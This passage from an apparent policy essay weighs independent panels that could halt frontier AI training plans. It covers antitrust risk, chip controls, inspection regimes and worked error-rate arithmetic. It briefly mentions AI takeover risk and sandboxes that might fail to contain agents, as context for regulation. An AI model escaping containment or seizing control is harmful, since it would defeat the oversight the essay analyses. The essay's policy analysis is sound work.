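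An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason, and lawyers have begun to write guides such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Developers might reduce the legal risk if each agreed separately to obey an independent panel instead of setting the pace of development together, but a court could still treat this as collusion through an intermediary. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in if its competitors stop developing.

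A government could avoid much of this by applying a finding to every developer under its authority. If a panel concluded that a certain kind of sandbox couldn't contain a certain kind of agent, a regulator could forbid all those developers to train such agents in it. The first company to submit a plan then wouldn't be at a disadvantage, and the others couldn't gain by avoiding review.

Getting other governments to do the same is harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline would be much less than a joint halt. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet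 Institute told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the coordination required was "highly unrealistic" at present.

### Controls on chips

Those who think a long pause is achievable mostly rely on controlling the chip supply. The Berkeley professors propose that factories stop making chips suitable for training and instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with a model's parameters built into the circuits. As these replaced the older chips, companies could go on selling AI services but would gradually lose the ability to train new frontier models. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, but warn that it might fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists.

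Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

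Choussat and Khoja think that inspectors could verify a halt without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read the logs, messages and code and question the staff. Sceptics reply that neither country would let a rival see so much, and that devices for checking chips without revealing secrets can't yet withstand tampering by a government. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets already leak through espionage and staff who change jobs. They add that American and Russian inspectors used to count warheads at each other's bases. They may well be right that inspection would work, but a government that learns its secrets are leaking may prefer to stop the leaks rather than let inspectors in. Choussat and Khoja accept that the obstacle is political will.

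If a panel suspends one training run at one American company for three months, an embedded evaluator can check whether the company's computers are running the job, so the panel doesn't need a chip treaty. Chip controls become necessary when the halt has to last longer than rivals would take to catch up.

### Whether a pause would be desirable

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first depends on whether other countries would also stop. Mowshowitz thinks the Chinese threat is manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, his case depends on the other two reasons, and Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's essay doesn't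 explain why he thinks AI can be built safely.

Scher and colleagues say that no one knows how to build superintelligence safely, and they are prepared to halt its development for decades. AI Futures Project wants a slowdown that governments could adjust as they learn more, and some of its members would start an aggressive slowdown immediately.

This dispute is mostly about pausing the whole field, whereas a panel would decide whether one plan should go ahead. Amodei accepts that a government should be able to block a particular run, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The panel would judge whether the AI in a single plan could be built safely, though it could be wrong too.

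### How often an adverse finding would be right

Suppose that 10 per cent of development plans are unacceptably dangerous, and that a panel rejects 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 are unacceptable, and the panel rejects 80 of them. It also rejects 90 of the 900 sound plans. Of its 170 rejections, 80, or about 47 per cent, are correct. Of the 830 plans it approves, 20, or about 2.4 per cent, are unacceptable.

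A panel that is wrong in more than half of its adverse findings may sound useless, but a halt can still be worthwhile. Let L be the loss to everyone, not just the decision-maker, from going ahead with an unacceptable plan. Let H be the cost of a halt, and *q* the probability that the adverse finding is correct. If the halt prevents the whole loss, it pays when

*q*L > H.

With *q* at 47 per cent, a halt is justified only if L is more than about 2.1 times H. If the halt prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, because a rival carries out a similar plan, L has to be more than 8.5 times H. The competition objection therefore raises the harm needed to justify a halt, but a possible catastrophe may easily exceed even the higher threshold.

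The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Plans that are unacceptable | Unacceptable plans caught | Sound plans wrongly rejected | Adverse findings that are correct | Approved plans that are unacceptable | A fully effective halt pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 2.1H |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13H |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% | 1.1H |
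| 10% | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% | 2.8H |
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3.1% | 4.4H |

Nobody knows which row of the table fits AI. The first column depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the group's own worked example, a government lets each leading developer run about a 1 per cent risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover, a limit the group calls enormously high. Nearly every frontier plan might be unacceptable under the aviation standard, while most might pass under the 1 per cent limit.

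The panel's accuracy is no easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so a panel could approve dangerous plans for years without anyone finding out. If its adverse findings always stop the project, nobody learns which rejected plans would have been harmless. Shika 2 was unusual because later evidence reversed the finding. An agency could test panels by giving them plans with deliberate flaws and counting how many they notice, but this would measure only how well they find flaws that somebody has already thought of.

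A panel also needs a standard to judge plans against. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written after the US government restricted two frontier models in June 2026, argues that officials who don't know what would make a model safe will answer "no" every time. A panel that rejected everything would catch every unacceptable plan, but its findings would carry no information. In the example, 10 per cent of its rejections would be correct, because 10 per cent of plans are unacceptable.

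### What a wrongful halt costs

A halt delays whatever good the model would have done. Amodei's father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Suppose, for illustration, that such treatments would save a million lives a year. Delaying all of them by six weeks would mean about 115,000 more deaths.

But a halt of six weeks needn't delay the treatments by six weeks. Eli Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining at Anthropic would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the same is true of medically useful capabilities, the loss falls to between about 5,500 and 8,200 lives. A halt too weak to reduce the danger much will usually do little harm to medical progress too. Anyone who argues that a halt would achieve nothing because research continues elsewhere can't also count the full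 loss of the halted research against it.

Some models can help defend against the same danger that led to their being halted. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes Project Glasswing, in which companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft used Anthropic's Mythos model to repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, but the White House refused, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. The refusal may have kept a dangerous tool away from attackers, but it also left more companies without the model's help in defending themselves. A panel reviewing such a model would have to estimate both effects.

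The export control order of June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a stop was wrong. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Stamos, who organised an open letter from cybersecurity leaders against the order. According to the letter, models of this class were quite good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but not uniquely good. If so, the order deprived customers of a tool while attackers could use others nearly as capable. But Stamos conceded that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, and he works for an AI security company. An independent panel could have tested how much better Mythos was than the alternatives before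 the government acted.

### False reassurance

Approving plans also carries risk, since 2.4 per cent of approved plans in the example are unacceptable. After 30 approvals, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one of the approved plans was unacceptable, assuming the errors are independent.

If approval doesn't change how developers behave, the panel still looks well worth having, because it cuts the number of unacceptable plans that go ahead from 100 to 20. But developers may relax after approval and cut back on monitoring. If that made one in ten of the 810 sound plans unacceptable, 101 unacceptable plans would go ahead, one more than with no review. If the panel caught only half of the unacceptable plans, it would take only about one in 16 sound plans becoming unacceptable to cancel the panel's benefit.

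Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, warn that under Amodei's proposals companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. By contrast, their colleagues say in a paper on pacing that risk assessment could be the best of the four options they consider, but they worry that companies would pressure the assessors and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

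A panel can limit the damage from a mistaken approval by approving only a stated configuration for a stated period, and by publishing its remaining doubts with the approval. Developers should also have to keep the safeguards the approval depends on. None of this helps if the panel can't recognise a dangerous plan. In that case a fixed limit on computing power may be safer, because nobody would mistake it for evidence that the model is harmless.

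### Suspension and cancellation

A suspension leaves time to find out whether the panel was wrong. If a second panel, equally accurate but with independent errors, reviewed all 170 adverse findings, it would confirm 64 of the 80 correct findings and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. About 88 per cent of the findings it confirmed would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if the two panels shared a background and used the same tests.

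The second review releases 81 sound plans, but also 16 unacceptable ones. If a suspension costs 10 and a cancellation 100, cancelling all 170 plans costs 17,000, while suspending them all and then cancelling the 73 that fail twice costs 9,000. The saving of 8,000 outweighs the damage from the 16 unacceptable plans only if L, the damage each one does, is less than 500, or five times the cost of a cancellation. A second review is therefore a sensible way to end a suspension when the possible harm is moderate, but when it is catastrophic, it is better to require the developer to correct the fault that the first panel found.

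Cancelling a training run is less final than cancelling a reactor. When Pacific Gas and Electric gave up its planned reactor at Bodega Bay, it left a hole in the ground. An AI developer keeps its chips, staff and any checkpoints, and it can submit nearly the same plan under another name a month later. A cancellation would therefore have to cover later plans with the same fault until the developer can show that it has corrected the problem. That makes it very similar to an indefinite suspension.
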